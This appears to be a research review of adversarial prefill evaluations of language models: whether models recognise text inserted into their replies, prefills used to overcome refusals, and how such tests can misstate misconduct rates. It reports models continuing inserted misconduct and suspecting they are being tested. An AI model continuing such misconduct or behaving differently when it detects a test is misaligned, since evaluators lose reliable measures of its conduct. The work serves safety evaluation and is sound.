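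Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,085 harmful requests and prefills chosen to overcome refusals. After the reply, they asked the model a similar question: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the reply 25.3% of the time on average.

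That figure needs a control too, because some models call almost any reply intentional. The researchers therefore calculated:

recognition gap = share of ordinary replies claimed as intended − share of prefilled replies claimed as intended

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap. It labeled about 87% of its ordinary replies as its own, compared with 12.7% of the prefilled ones, a difference of 74 points. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

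The models did not necessarily recognise the other three-quarters of the prefills. When the researchers instead asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the Qwen models nearly always said no, with or without a prefill. Their denials of intent also depended on whether the prefill was harmful. After a harmless prefill on an unrelated subject, the gap almost disappeared for the Qwen models. It remained for the Gemma models, so they noticed something other than harmful content.

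To test whether refusal was involved, Nguyen and colleagues edited six models' weights to remove the activation pattern most closely tied to refusal. The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in every model. Removing random patterns also narrowed the gap in several models, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network. Still, for the Qwen models, "I didn't mean to say that" looks more like a late refusal than recognition of inserted text.

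These results therefore don't contradict the low detection rates that Wang and colleagues found in open models. Their test used harmless text and asked directly about insertion, so a model couldn't get the right answer by objecting to the content.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to claim ordinary replies and reject prefilled ones. The gap between how often they claimed each kind widened in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, but the models didn't get better at answering the question about tampering. The training also made most models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill. The largest increase was 28.6 points, in Gemma-3-27B.

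### Which way the error runs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model would continue misconduct that it took to be its own. Let d be the share of transcripts that it recognises as foreign, m₁ its rate of misconduct when it recognises them, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't:

measured misconduct = d × m₁ + (1 − d) × m₀

Suppose a model recognizes that it didn't write the prefilled text 60% of the time (d), and continues the misconduct in 5% of those cases (m₁) and 30% of the others (m₀). The test will measure a misconduct rate of 15%, half the 30% the evaluator wanted to know. A good result may then mean only that the model recognized the text as foreign, and it could behave worse after starting the misconduct itself.

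Nobody has established that models misbehave less when they recognize prefilled text, so we can't assume that recognition makes these tests understate the problem. In the preference test, Opus 4.5 often detected an inserted opening and followed it anyway. A model that takes a transcript for fiction might even continue the misconduct more readily, and the test would then overstate the problem.

The ranking of the models also suggests that recognizing inserted text isn't the main reason for good scores. Sonnet 4.5 detected nearly 100% of the insertions that the researchers had rewritten in pirate dialect, while Haiku 4.5 detected 37%. Yet Sonnet continued the misconduct in about 24% of the transcripts and Haiku in about 8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Haiku did better because its safety training was more recent. The detection figures come from a different task, so the comparison is only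 suggestive.

A bad result is harder to dismiss, because the model did continue the misconduct. But, as with the forced "Yes" in the earlier example, the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the model would get that far by itself. If a model reaches that point in one run out of 10,000 and continues the misconduct 30% of the time, it does so in 3 runs out of 100,000. That could still matter for a model with millions of users, but it is far less often than in 30% of all runs. If the model would never reach that point by itself, the result shows only what could happen when someone else edits its replies.

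Even a well-chosen prefill may not reproduce the state the evaluator wants to study. A model that reached the same point by itself would usually have stored traces of an intention to write that text, whereas a prefilled model may have been about to write something else. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore warn against treating behaviour after a prefill as natural, even when the inserted text is good reasoning.

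### Prefill results in company reports

Companies now report how models respond when misconduct is inserted into their side of a conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a measure called full-turn prefill susceptibility. An investigator model writes complete harmful replies in the tested model's voice, and a judge scores how concerning the tested model's later behaviour is. The audit included about 4,100 investigations per model, but the judge gives this score only for those in which the investigator used a prefill.

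Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Claude Opus 5 and less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In its earlier assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic had reported that the model was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, although most other alignment measures had improved. Sonnet 5 also voiced suspicion of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Anthropic says that the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Those comparisons could mislead if one model recognises inserted replies more often than another. The audit includes several reliability measures, such as how often the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, but none of them tracks whether the model recognised the inserted replies.

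Some of the investigations also prefilled the model's private reasoning, which commercial users can't do. Prefilling the reasoning helps find weaknesses, but it makes the score a poor estimate of what an outside attacker could achieve.

### Making the tests more informative

The most faithful prefill is one that the model wrote in the same situation. An evaluator can run the model many times, keep the runs in which misconduct begins, and sample new continuations from that point. But when misconduct occurs in only one run in 10,000, finding those runs requires the extensive sampling that prefilling was meant to avoid. Text that the model wrote in answer to a different question is easier to obtain but less faithful, since it can still conflict with what the model would otherwise have written.

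An easier compromise is to imitate the model's usual writing. Wang and colleagues had each model rewrite its insertions after seeing five of its ordinary replies. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to zero for openings and from 9% to zero for earlier replies. For Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning. Resistance fell by less, as expected if it depends mainly on the model's preferences.

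These results come from questions about mugs and weekends. A model may have no ordinary replies that resemble an attempt to steal data, so the method could work less well where evaluators most need it. A model can also react to inserted text without reporting it, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that the insertion had no effect.

Evaluators can also check how much a model's ability to recognise inserted text affects their own test. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately. Mixing in transcripts the model really wrote, in the same format and with similar rates of success, lets evaluators estimate how often it mistakes its own writing for inserted text. Inserting text that matches the model's usual behaviour helps show whether it reacts to the content or to the source. The raw requests sent to the model are also worth inspecting, since the hidden tags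 were visible only there.

A test should ask the model about inserted text only after measuring its behaviour, because raising the possibility earlier can change that behaviour. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that its replies might contain inserted text, detection rose by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. The warning also made the model wrongly depart from its own answer more often when its earlier replies were unaltered, with the rate rising from 1% to 12%.

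A model's self-reports about whether its reply was compromised are even less suitable as a safeguard in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking potentially harmful output with a separate system instead.
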